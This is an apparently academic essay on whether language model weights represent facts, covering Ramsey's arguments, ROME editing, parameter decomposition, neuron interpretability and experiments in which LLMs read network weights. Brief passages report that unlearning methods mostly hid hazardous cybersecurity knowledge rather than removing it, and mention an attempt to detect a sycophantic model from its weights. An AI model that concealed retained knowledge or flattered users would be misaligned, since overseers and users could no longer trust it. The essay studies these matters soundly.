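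Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a network might encode propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. For example, a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that it is hard to find in the raw contents, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a similar hidden encoding in networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

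They found the idea that beliefs are patterns of activation less convincing. For "Dogs have fur", the four intermediate units of Network A took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence had its own such pattern. But people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. They thought identifying a belief with the disposition to produce a pattern didn't help either, because nothing would separate one such disposition from another. The same point about duration applies to language models, so if a model stores the tower's location between prompts, it must store it in the weights.

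### What the critics replied

Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that these networks have no separate part for each proposition, but denies that this leaves the representation of a single proposition without a causal role. That would follow only if a representation had to occupy a discrete structure to have effects, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A belief could likewise be discrete in psychology while its physical basis looks like an arbitrary tangle in a theory of weights.

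This seems right as a reply about beliefs, but it is less help in deciding whether weights represent facts. That requires saying which tangle of weights goes with which fact, much as geneticists can trace a condition to a gene.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, built a network intended as a counterexample to the 1990 argument. They took the core of that argument to be that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. As Egan describes it, one could add or delete a single distributed representation in this very simple network. Ramsey answered that no feature of the model was both really distributed and causally discrete. He was more willing to concede that networks that store the same fact may have something in common.

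The philosopher Andy Clark argued instead that common sense makes no claims about inner mechanisms, and that a system counts as having beliefs largely because of how it behaves. Stich objected that philosophers were guessing at what ordinary people think, and that only empirical work could settle it. Even if Clark is right about beliefs, his argument doesn't show that a particular fact is represented in the weights. A model could count as believing that the tower is in Paris because of how it behaves, without any part of its weights carrying that content.

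### Two landmarks in one matrix

Ramsey's claims can be checked by hand on the two-landmark matrix W. Its rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), and the key for the Brandenburg Gate is (0.6, 0.8). The tower's answer depends only on the left-hand column, because the second entry of its key is zero. The gate's answer depends on both columns, so every weight that affects the tower's answer also affects the gate's. In a real model, few entries of a key are exactly zero, so nearly every weight in a matrix has some effect on nearly every answer.

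Yet the rank-one edit that moved the tower to Berlin changed all four weights but left the gate's answer at (0.6, 1). Like Henry's forgetting, it altered only one item. The changes in the left-hand column gave the tower its new answer, and the changes in the right-hand column cancelled their effect on the gate. Without the right-hand changes, the gate's answer would have moved to (0, 1.24).

The reason for this becomes clear when W is written as the sum of two grids, T and G:

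| Grid | Top row | Bottom row | Output for the tower's key | Output for the gate's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1, −0.75) | (0.6, −0.45) | (1, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| G | (0, 0.75) | (0, 1.25) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 1) |
| W = T + G | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |

T produces everything the memory returns for the tower and has no effect on what it returns for the gate, and G does the reverse. The edit replaced T with a grid whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, −0.75) and left G unchanged. T and G also pass the Clouseau test, since the tower's key draws on T and G contributes nothing. This holds even though the two grids share the same weights. The top right weight of W is 0 only because −0.75 from T and 0.75 from G cancel.

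Superposition therefore does not, by itself, prevent a fact from having its own part of the weights. That part consists of contributions to weights, so nobody could find it by sorting the weights into two groups. An engineer who knows about T can explain why the memory returned mostly Paris for the tower, and can predict how replacing T will affect each landmark. Ramsey thought networks could not have this kind of specificity. However, it shows only that T has a causal role, which a firing pin also has without representing anything.

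The division into T and G also depends on the keys. Suppose the four numbers in W stayed the same but the rest of the network sent the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. T would then return (−0.75, −0.45) for the second key, so replacing T would affect both answers. The correct division would be into W's left-hand and right-hand columns.

This dependence may not be very damaging, because computer memory has it too. When a sentence is stored in scattered parts of memory, those parts belong together only because of how the program looks them up. But the dependence means that a claim about what in the weights carries a fact is always partly a claim about the rest of the network.

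A more serious limit is that the exact division works because there are two keys and two dimensions. If a third landmark has the key (0.8, 0.6), T contributes (0.35, 0.21) to its answer, so moving the tower changes that answer too. Large models almost certainly store more facts than their vectors have entries. The change may still be small, but researchers have to measure it.

### Changing one fact in a large model

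Meng and colleagues made such measurements in 2022. Their causal tracing experiments had pointed to the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), used the rank-one update to rewrite a single matrix in one of those layers so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They tested each edit on the original prompt, paraphrases of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects, meaning other things for which the old answer was correct. For example, an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris should not change where it places the Louvre.

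In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. When one layer was instead given ordinary further training on the new fact, that figure fell to 40.4%. The edits were therefore fairly selective, and their effect extended well beyond the exact wording of the prompt.

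These scores are lenient because they record only which of two answers is more probable. The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts, but by only 62.7 points on paraphrases. Part of the edit's effect therefore depended on the wording of the prompt.

The edits also changed only some of what follows from a fact. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, a model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, an example Budding uses to argue that models have tacit knowledge. But Meng and colleagues also found that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested about 5,000 edits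 for their consequences, such as the answers to questions that combine the edited fact with another one. The editing methods it examined did not produce consistent changes.

An edit of this kind seems to replace an association that leads from a subject, such as the tower, to an attribute, such as being in Paris. The fact that the tower is in Paris is broader than this association, because it is equally a fact about Paris. If the vehicle is whatever a single edit can replace, its content is probably narrower than the fact, or the fact has several vehicles.

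### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Causal tracing seemed to show where to edit, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that the facts were there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing shows a large effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced individual facts, mostly in GPT-J, then edited each fact at a range of layers and compared the results.

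The researchers found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. The choice of layer predicted success well, because some layers are better to edit than others whatever the fact, and the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing to that prediction.

The result is less paradoxical if activations are distinguished from weights. Causal tracing restores activations, so it shows where information that matters for the answer is present while the model processes a prompt. Weights in earlier layers may have put that information there. An edit changes weights, and it can succeed by adding a strong new signal at a point that the old signal only passes through. A successful edit therefore shows that changing these weights is enough to produce a new answer, but not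 that the old answer came from them. The old association may still be in place, outweighed by the new one.

Work from 2026 mostly strengthens this caution. The alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found give a model more than one way to reach the same attribute, so disabling the usual one may not remove the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that researchers usually have to change many of a model's units before it gets a fact wrong, but that these units generally stand for concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

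The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget. It tested publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These methods differ from rank-one editing, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it is a clear case of a model that stops giving an answer while its weights still hold the information needed to give it.

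The editing evidence therefore counts more strongly against one of Ramsey's points than the other. People can change a subject's attribute with limited effects on neighbouring subjects, which would be surprising if all of a network's know-how were inseparable, but this does not show which weights held the original fact.

### Splitting the weights into components

Editing begins with a fact that someone has chosen. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that appeared in 2025, begins with the weights and searches for their natural parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the whole set of weights as a sum:

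weights = component 1 + component 2 + …

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so components can overlap completely. An optimisation procedure adjusts them to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A simple component is roughly one that can be written as a few columns multiplied by a few rows.

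For the landmark matrix and its two keys, these conditions pick out T and G and rule out the two products that went into W. The product for the tower returns (1, 0) on its own, whereas the memory returns (1, 0.6). The method divides a network according to what it does, including interference, so the parts it finds can differ from the facts someone meant to store.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that handled more features than it had dimensions. The method recovered components close to the known mechanisms, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation by using pieces of individual matrices, each the product of one column and one row. The procedure estimates how much each piece matters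 for every input. It then removes random amounts of the pieces it estimates to be unimportant, and adjusts the pieces and the estimates so that the output stays the same.

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, so it comes closer than anything else to finding the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would undermine their case. It also needs realistic inputs, which is consistent with the point that the weights alone do not determine the division. The 2025 tests show that components can be separable despite superposition, but they used toy networks, so it remains open whether any component of a large language model corresponds to the tower's location.

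### Single neurons

Late in 2026, researchers returned to a much simpler way of dividing the weights, which groups together the incoming and outgoing weights of each feed-forward unit, or neuron. Most researchers had given up on this because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

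In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Researchers had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

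Cammarata, counting positive and negative activations separately, estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the news report quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

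More systematic studies give the hypothesis some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's workings as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They found that in a model that sends each token through just a few of its feed-forward blocks, switching off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks raised prediction error by only 2.9%.

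That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation of a single answer may therefore involve more parts as models grow, even if each part becomes easier to describe.

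These counts concern activations, since they record how many neurons a model needs to process a token. Shone and Dunlap examine the weights more directly, by looking at what a neuron's outgoing weights add to the running total. A neuron may become active in many contexts, but they found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron's outgoing weights therefore seem to have a fairly stable effect, more stable than we would expect if know-how were spread over every weight, as Ramsey describes.

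However, a neuron with one effect can serve more than one fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its outgoing weights have the same effect for both facts, so whatever distinguishes the facts has to lie in what activates the neuron and in the other neurons that take part. If the fact about the Eiffel Tower works like this, its vehicle is a combination of neurons, some of which also help the model to place the Louvre in Paris. Neurons could then be as clean as Cammarata hopes while the facts built from them remained superimposed.

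## Whether weights work as receptors

Many philosophers and neuroscientists start their explanations of representation from detection. A receptor is a state that reliably accompanies some condition and is in the system because it does. If the weights that produce "Paris" were receptors for the tower's location, they would represent it according to the theory Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s.

### Indication and function

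Dretske first held that a state V indicates a condition T only if T is certain whenever V occurs. Facchin explains why this was too strict. Suppose a smoke detector's cell signals because of smoke seven times in ten and because of steam the other three times. Only "smoke or steam" is certain given the signal, so that is all the cell would indicate, and steam could never cause a false alarm. Dretske's revised definition requires only that V make T more likely:

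P(T | V) > P(T)

T must also be one of the alternatives that could hold when V occurs. If smoke is present one time in a thousand overall, the signal raises the probability of smoke to 0.7, so the cell indicates smoke, and by the same reasoning it also indicates steam.

Under the other half of the theory, the cell represents whichever of these it has the function of indicating. A state has the function of indicating T if the system recruited it because it indicates T. Engineers put the cell in the detector because it signals smoke, so a signal caused by steam is an error. A state without such a function cannot misrepresent anything. The level of the sea, for example, indicates the position of the moon but does not have the function of indicating it.

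Design and natural selection can both recruit an indicator, but Dretske relied mostly on learning by reward. In this kind of learning, an animal already has an inner state that correlates with, say, the presence of food, and reward connects that state to a useful movement because of what the state indicates.

Indication need not be causal. A network's weights can indicate where the Eiffel Tower is even if the tower never acted on them, because the definition requires only that the weights make some location more probable.

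### Ramsey's case against receptors

Ramsey accepts that Dretske's theory can give content to a receptor, but denies that it gives the receptor a representational role. A thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating temperature, but it is still only a relay, like a gun's firing pin. Panrepresentationalism is the view that all such devices represent something, and most philosophers see it as a reason to reject a theory that implies it.

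Ramsey's other example, the immune system, has no designer. It therefore does not answer him to say that the strip has its function only because engineers gave it one, whereas learning creates functions without a designer, as a defender might.

In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) describes how Ramsey applies the same criticism to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Millikan holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that demand exertion, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Ramsey sees no more reason to call this a representational function than to call filtering blood one. He thinks scientists who study neural networks keep the word "representation" mostly out of habit, much as astronomers kept referring to Ptolemy's celestial spheres after Copernicus had made them redundant.

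Ramsey's objection applies to networks because researchers often say that a unit represents whatever input its activity correlates with most closely. But that claim is about activations, and weights face a different difficulty before his objection arises.

### Fixed weights and changing activations

In Dretske's theory, strictly speaking, a barometer does not represent the air pressure. Its being in one state rather than another represents the pressure as having one value rather than another. A trained model's weights stay in the same state for every prompt. If w is the event of the weights having their actual values, then during use P(w) = 1, and

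P(T | w) = P(T and w) / P(w) = P(T)

The weights therefore don't raise the probability of any condition, so they cannot indicate that a prompt mentions the tower, that a user is in Paris, or anything else that changes while the model runs.

The most natural fix for the receptor analogy is to call the activation the receptor and say that the weights set its tuning. This fits current work on single neurons well, since a neuron's activation varies with the text while its weights determine what it responds to and what it adds to the model's internal state. Shone and Dunlap, for example, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

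But this gives the receptor the wrong content. Suppose a model has a unit for the Eiffel Tower like the one Yona and colleagues found for Barack Obama. Its activation makes it more likely that the text is about the tower, but not that the tower is in Paris, since the tower is there whether or not anyone mentions it. A later activation that favours the word "Paris" indicates, at best, that the text calls for that word. In a model trained to place the tower in Rome, the first activation could be the same and would lead to "Rome". The fact therefore seems to lie in the weights that link the two activations.

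So the repair works for receptors but not for weights. A weight is like the screw in a thermostat that sets the temperature at which the strip closes the circuit. The screw strongly affects what the thermostat does, but it does not detect anything.

### Covariation across training runs

Another repair is to consider how a model was trained as well as how it is used. A milestone stays the same while travellers pass, yet it can indicate the distance to Paris because the mason would have carved a different number at another location. Similarly, weights might indicate a fact because training would have produced different weights if the fact had been different.

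Imagine 100 models that differ in their random starting weights. Half train on text that puts the tower in Paris, and half on text that puts it in Rome. Let V be some property of the weights that goes with an answer of "Paris". Training is imperfect, so suppose V appears in 48 of the Paris models and 2 of the Rome models. Then

P(text put the tower in Paris) = 50/100 = 0.5
P(text put the tower in Paris | V) = 48/50 = 0.96

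By Dretske's definition, V indicates that the training text stated that the tower is in Paris, but it does not yet indicate anything about the tower itself. The real tower is in Paris in all 100 cases, so the probability that it is there is 1 with or without V.

For V to indicate where the tower is, the tower's location has to vary and the text has to follow it. Imagine, then, a larger set of cases in which the tower is equally likely to be in either city, and text gives the right city with probability r. If the location affects the weights only through the text,

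P(tower in Paris | V) = 0.96r + 0.04(1 − r)

If the text is right nine times in ten, the result is 0.868, well above the starting value of 0.5. If it is right half the time, the result is exactly 0.5, and V provides no evidence about the tower. If it is right one time in ten, the result falls to 0.132, so weights that favour "Paris" are evidence for Rome. The weights are direct evidence of what was in the text, but they are evidence about the world only to the extent that the text was reliable. The text about the Eiffel Tower was very reliable, but a popular misconception could affect the weights just as clearly.

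This argument needs a property V that someone can identify in the weights, and a list of the weights' values is not enough. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, a blog post about 1,569 small trained networks, reports that networks trained on the same task from different random starts had activation directions that overlapped no more than expected by chance. After a rotation aligned them, the overlap in early layers was 0.99. V would therefore have to be a pattern that stays the same despite such differences, or one identified by its place in the network, like the component T of the landmark matrix.

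Some properties of this kind do track training closely. Henry found that in all 240 networks that had learned their task, the first layer had exactly one fewer significant dimension than the task had classes, so an observer could work out the number of classes from the weights. But the number of classes is a property of a whole task, and is much coarser than a detail like a single city.

Dretske's theory requires that V indicate something, and also that the network have V because V indicates it. Training changes a weight when the predicted word differs from the word in the text, without comparing the prediction with the tower itself. So if training recruits V for matching anything, it recruits V for matching the text. A model trained on the Rome text would then be accurate about what it has the function of indicating, although its answer about the tower is false.

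Developers can widen the function by rewarding answers that graders have checked, since design is also a form of recruitment. But weights fit Dretske's account only loosely. In his examples, an indicator exists before learning gives it a function, whereas training creates the pattern in the weights and its effects on the output together.

### Language models that read weights

Researchers had already built specialised tools for recovering information about a network's training from its weights. In November 2026, several studies tested whether general-purpose language models could do the same. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and reported that it could identify what the networks had learned to do. In one test, it read 17,253 weights without any tools and identified the game as Breakout,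 in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, with 99% confidence. It also named the other three games correctly.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, checked that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights, so different answers had to come from the weights. Qwen 3.8 27B also identified Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man on a laptop, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

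But the prompts helped a good deal by labelling the network's inputs as the agent, moving objects, rewards or obstacles, each at known positions on a grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to plot how strongly the first layer responded to each position. The plot for Breakout showed the player's paddle as a line along the bottom. The information was in the weights, but with the inputs labelled, it was about as easy to read as a picture.

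Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that only three of the experiments by Takehi and colleagues involved reading raw weights without code, and that the largest of those networks had about 172,000 weights. The experiments on real language models let Astra write programs, but it still failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two versions of a model was sycophantic (trained to agree with the user).

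In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote the grading rules before each experiment. The game-playing networks in this version received 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, with no grid or labels. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. The prompts always allowed the answer "untrained", and Claude gave it for all ten untrained networks across the reading experiments.

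Claude correctly found the bytes with unusually large weights, so it could tell which inputs mattered. For Pong and Breakout, it then identified what those inputs were from memory rather than from the weights, by matching the bytes to published maps of what each byte means in each game.

Claude did worse when its memory suggested the wrong answer. Kundu also trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded their inputs and outputs to the same shape. That shape happened to match a standard task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. It scored 7 out of 20 on the unaltered networks and 6 out of 20 with a different shape. Other tests compared each network with a copy whose hidden units had been reordered, which doesn't change the output. Claude did about as well on the reordered Atari networks, but Kundu considers this control almost trivial for a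 reader like Claude.

The language results come closest to the Paris and Rome models, because the networks shared a design but learned from different texts. Three small language models were each trained on one of Python code, English, or Japanese in Roman letters. Readers received only the middle layers. Astra named the right language in all six attempts, though Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so it was right five times.

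Yet Claude had estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 directions to distinguish characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. The weights did contain information about the training text, but Claude misread it. A reader's failure is therefore poor evidence that the weights lack the information, and a correct guess is also poor evidence that the reader got it from the weights.

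Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, more directly separated what the reader contributes from what the weights contribute. Claude read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, including some trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes. From the weights of one CIFAR-10 classifier, Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence and found that the output weights split the classes into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude found the same split in its new position but still used the standard order of the class names, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

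A classifier of satellite images gave a similar result. The network was 99.57% accurate, but Claude thought it classified animal photographs and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and following so many weights by hand may be too hard for any reader. Still, the renumbering shows how a reader can find a real relation among outputs and supply the wrong content for it. A reader who supplied the right content might also be getting it from somewhere other than the weights.

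Tests of small readers need even more basic controls. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests in which language models choose which of six shapes a network has learned. One control removes the weights from the prompt. Another replaces them with the name of the shape, to check that the reader can choose the right letter when given the answer.

Memorizing datasets does not help a model predict arbitrary associations from weights. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. Each transformer had learned a random assignment of tokens to ten classes, and the language model was given a different transformer at every training step. It could not learn the whole calculation at once, but after training on simpler stages,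 it began the last stage with 88 to 93% accuracy on transformers it had never been given, compared with about 10% for guessing.

An arbitrary assignment is a fair stand-in for a fact like the tower's location, so this is good evidence that an outsider can recover individual items from weights. The result is unsurprising because the weights and the network's design together determine every output, and the reader in effect learned another way to compute those outputs.

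These experiments support the second repair as far as indication goes, but they do not show that the networks use the information. Reading facts from the weights is like counting a tree's rings to learn its age, and much of what was recovered would be useless to the network itself. For example, a network that plays Breakout has to move the paddle, and a record that Breakout was the game it learned would not help it do that.

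### Weights as structuring causes

Dretske's theory offers another role for weights through its distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause, which explains why the bell rings now. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, which explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than opening the garage. In a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause, and the weights explain why it leads to "Paris" rather than "Rome". Strictly, training is the structuring cause and the weights are the connection it produced, but either can explain why the prompt has its effect.

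This describes the weights better than the first two repairs do, and it weakens the comparison with a firing pin. The pin passes on an effect by moving, but the weights stay fixed when a prompt arrives and determine which effects follow from which inputs, so "relay" describes an activation better than a weight.

However, this does not make the weights representations. For Dretske, content helps explain behavior because an inner state indicated something, and learning connected that state to a movement for that reason. The content belongs to that state. The connection is like a doorbell's wire, which explains why pressing the button rings the bell but is not about visitors.

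### Whether the defence of receptors extends to weights

Ramsey's critics have mostly defended states that respond to something. Morgan argues that receptors do not really differ from the structural representations that Ramsey accepts. If that is right, Ramsey loses his main reason for rejecting receptors. But Morgan also finds such states in plants and concludes that neither kind is distinctively mental. Morgan's argument also applies only to states that are already receptors, and weights are not receptors while the network is in use.

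Sprevak's defence depends on a state's wider role, such as an edge detector's place in a model of a scene. A unit for the Eiffel Tower could qualify on this basis, since its activation combines with others to produce answers about where the tower is or who built it. The weights connect these states, but the defence supports attributing content only to the states themselves.

Rupert's version comes closest to applying to weights. A model's weights are part of a system that explains intelligent behaviour, and they result from backpropagation, which Rupert counts as cognitive processing. Rank-one edits suggest that particular changes to the weights can affect answers about one subject much more than answers about others. If tracking can happen across training runs, and not only from moment to moment, a pattern in the weights could meet all three of Rupert's conditions for a detector, though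 it would still track the training text most directly.

Ramsey could answer this extended version with a different device, a house key. Its notches never change in use, but they covary with the pins of the lock across the keys that a locksmith might have cut, and the locksmith cut them that way because of the lock. The key thus has both indication and a function, yet it opens the door without representing anything. Rupert can reply that a key does not belong to a system that explains intelligent behaviour. That difference is real, but the reply relies mostly on the system that the pattern belongs to, and very little on the covariation that was supposed to make the pattern a receptor.

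## Whether weights resemble what they store

The notches on a house key covary with the pins of its lock and also match them one by one, much as the distances between dots on a map match the distances between cities. Ramsey thinks that this kind of match, unlike covariation, can give a structure the role of representing something. One of his examples, which Morgan describes, is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road without any means of detecting the road. The groove stays the same throughout the journey, as a trained model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and Ramsey doesn't count this against the groove's being a representation.

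### Structural resemblance

Two things can resemble each other by sharing a property, such as colour or mass. O'Brien and Opie call this first-order resemblance. It can't explain how weights represent an iron tower, because the two share hardly any properties. In second-order resemblance, relations among the parts of one thing mirror relations among the parts of another. For example, a longer column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature, although length and temperature are different properties. When the relations in the representing vehicle are physical, such as differences in length or in the size of a weight, O'Brien and Opie call this structural resemblance.

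Facchin breaks the definition into three requirements, which a map illustrates. At least some parts of the vehicle must each correspond to exactly one part of the target, as three dots correspond to Paris, Berlin and Warsaw. Some relation among the parts of the vehicle must correspond to a relation among the parts of the target, as distance on paper corresponds to distance on the ground. Finally, the two correspondences must agree. If a* is whatever a corresponds to, then

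if a and b stand in the vehicle's relation, a* and b* stand in the target's relation

Berlin is about 880 km from Paris and 520 km from Warsaw. On a map at a scale of 1 to 10 million, those distances are about 8.8 cm and 5.2 cm. If the printer swapped the labels for Paris and Warsaw, every dot would still stand for one city, but both distances from Berlin would be wrong.

Resemblance of this kind is very common, and it runs in both directions. Paris resembles its maps, for example, but doesn't represent them. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski therefore adds three conditions, modelled on ordinary maps. The system must use the resemblance to guide its actions towards the target, as a traveller uses the distances on a map to choose a route. The vehicle must be decouplable from the target, as a map is when the traveller plans the route from another country. The system must also be able to detect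 errors in the vehicle, as the traveller can if the map keeps leading to dead ends.

Weights easily meet the decoupling condition. Its strong form requires that the system have no causal contact with the target, and a model running in a data centre has no contact with the Eiffel Tower when it answers. The tower did affect the weights earlier, through what people wrote about it, but past contact can't matter, because the tower also affected printed maps, through the work of surveyors, and they still meet the condition. Still, meeting the condition means less for weights than it would for a sensor. The condition is meant to separate states that only react to what is present from states that can work in its absence, and weights don't react to anything during use.

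The condition about errors is harder to satisfy. Training detects and corrects errors about the text, but only until training ends. A model with web access might later correct its answer about the tower, but its weights would not change.

Such a check may also fail to detect errors in the representations themselves. Gładziejewski accepts that a failure can come either from a bad map or from bad use of a good one, and Facchin replies that a system which can't tell these apart detects only failures, not errors in its representations. If a model answers "Rome", the stored association may be wrong, or the model may have retrieved a correct association badly. Backpropagation doesn't separate the two, because it adjusts any weight that contributed to the error. Some philosophers would drop the condition altogether.

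The remaining condition is guidance. Weights certainly guide what a model does, since changing them changes its answers, but the resemblance itself has to do the guiding. The system must therefore be sensitive to relations among the parts of the representational vehicle, a requirement that the philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed in detail. The toy car is sensitive to the order of the bends in its groove. Testing weights in the same way requires first finding out what they resemble.

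### The colour networks

O'Brien and Opie looked for such a resemblance in networks that sort colours, a task they took from earlier work by Laakso and Cottrell. They used 523 reflectance spectra of cards from the *Munsell Book of Color*, a standard set of colour samples. Each spectrum records how much light a card reflects at 61 evenly spaced wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. Each network had an input unit for each wavelength, three hidden units (units between input and output) and five output units for sorting the cards into red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

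The activations of the hidden units resembled the colours. Similarities and differences among the activation patterns corresponded to those among the spectra, and each colour category had its own region of activation space. But O'Brien and Opie argue that this cannot explain how the network sorts the cards, because the activations are products of the processing, generated by the weights between the input and hidden units. On their definition, a process is a computation only if the contents of representations shape its course, so they needed to show that the weights have content too.

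The whole weight matrices of the 20 trained networks were uncorrelated with one another. If each network's weights had resembled the colours in some simple, weight-by-weight way, they should also have resembled the other networks' weights.

They then examined the weights leading into each hidden unit, which they call its fan-in. In these networks a fan-in has 61 weights, one per wavelength. For this they trained a new series of networks on an easier task, again with three hidden units, using about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue. They plotted each fan-in in order of wavelength, beside the mean spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, one unit's weights had the shape of the mean red spectrum, another's the mean green and the third's the mean blue. The weights in the "red" fan-in, for example, were broadly larger at wavelengths where red cards reflect more light.

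Two networks could each contain these three shapes and still look quite different weight by weight, because nothing determines in advance which hidden unit gets which colour.

### Why the resemblance is supposed to matter

A hidden unit's response depends on the dot product of its fan-in with the input. O'Brien and Opie describe the fan-in as a filter for inputs of a particular shape. In a version with three wavelength bands, suppose the mean spectra are as follows and each hidden unit's weights equal one row.

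| Colour | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A card with the spectrum (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) then produces these dot products:

red unit: 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.63
green unit: 0.02 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.32
blue unit: 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.22

The red unit responds most. Reordering its weights to (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) lowers its dot product with the same card to 0.33, almost the same as the green unit's. The three values are unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from their order. The network is therefore sensitive to relations among the weights, as the guidance condition requires.

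O'Brien and Opie answer Ramsey, who had found no explanatory reason to call weights representations, by arguing that the resemblance that gives a fan-in its content also determines how strongly the unit responds to each card. On their account, the content therefore helps explain the unit's response, unlike the meaning of a singer's words, which plays no part in explaining why her voice shatters a glass.

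The answer has some merit, but much of it would also apply to the house key. A key turns because its notches fit the pins, and cutting the same notches in a different order would stop it from working. O'Brien and Opie could reply that a key either fits or doesn't, whereas the three fan-ins together place every card on a map of colour that shows how similar the cards are to one another. That is much more like representation. However, the map consists of the hidden units' activations, and the fan-ins produce it.

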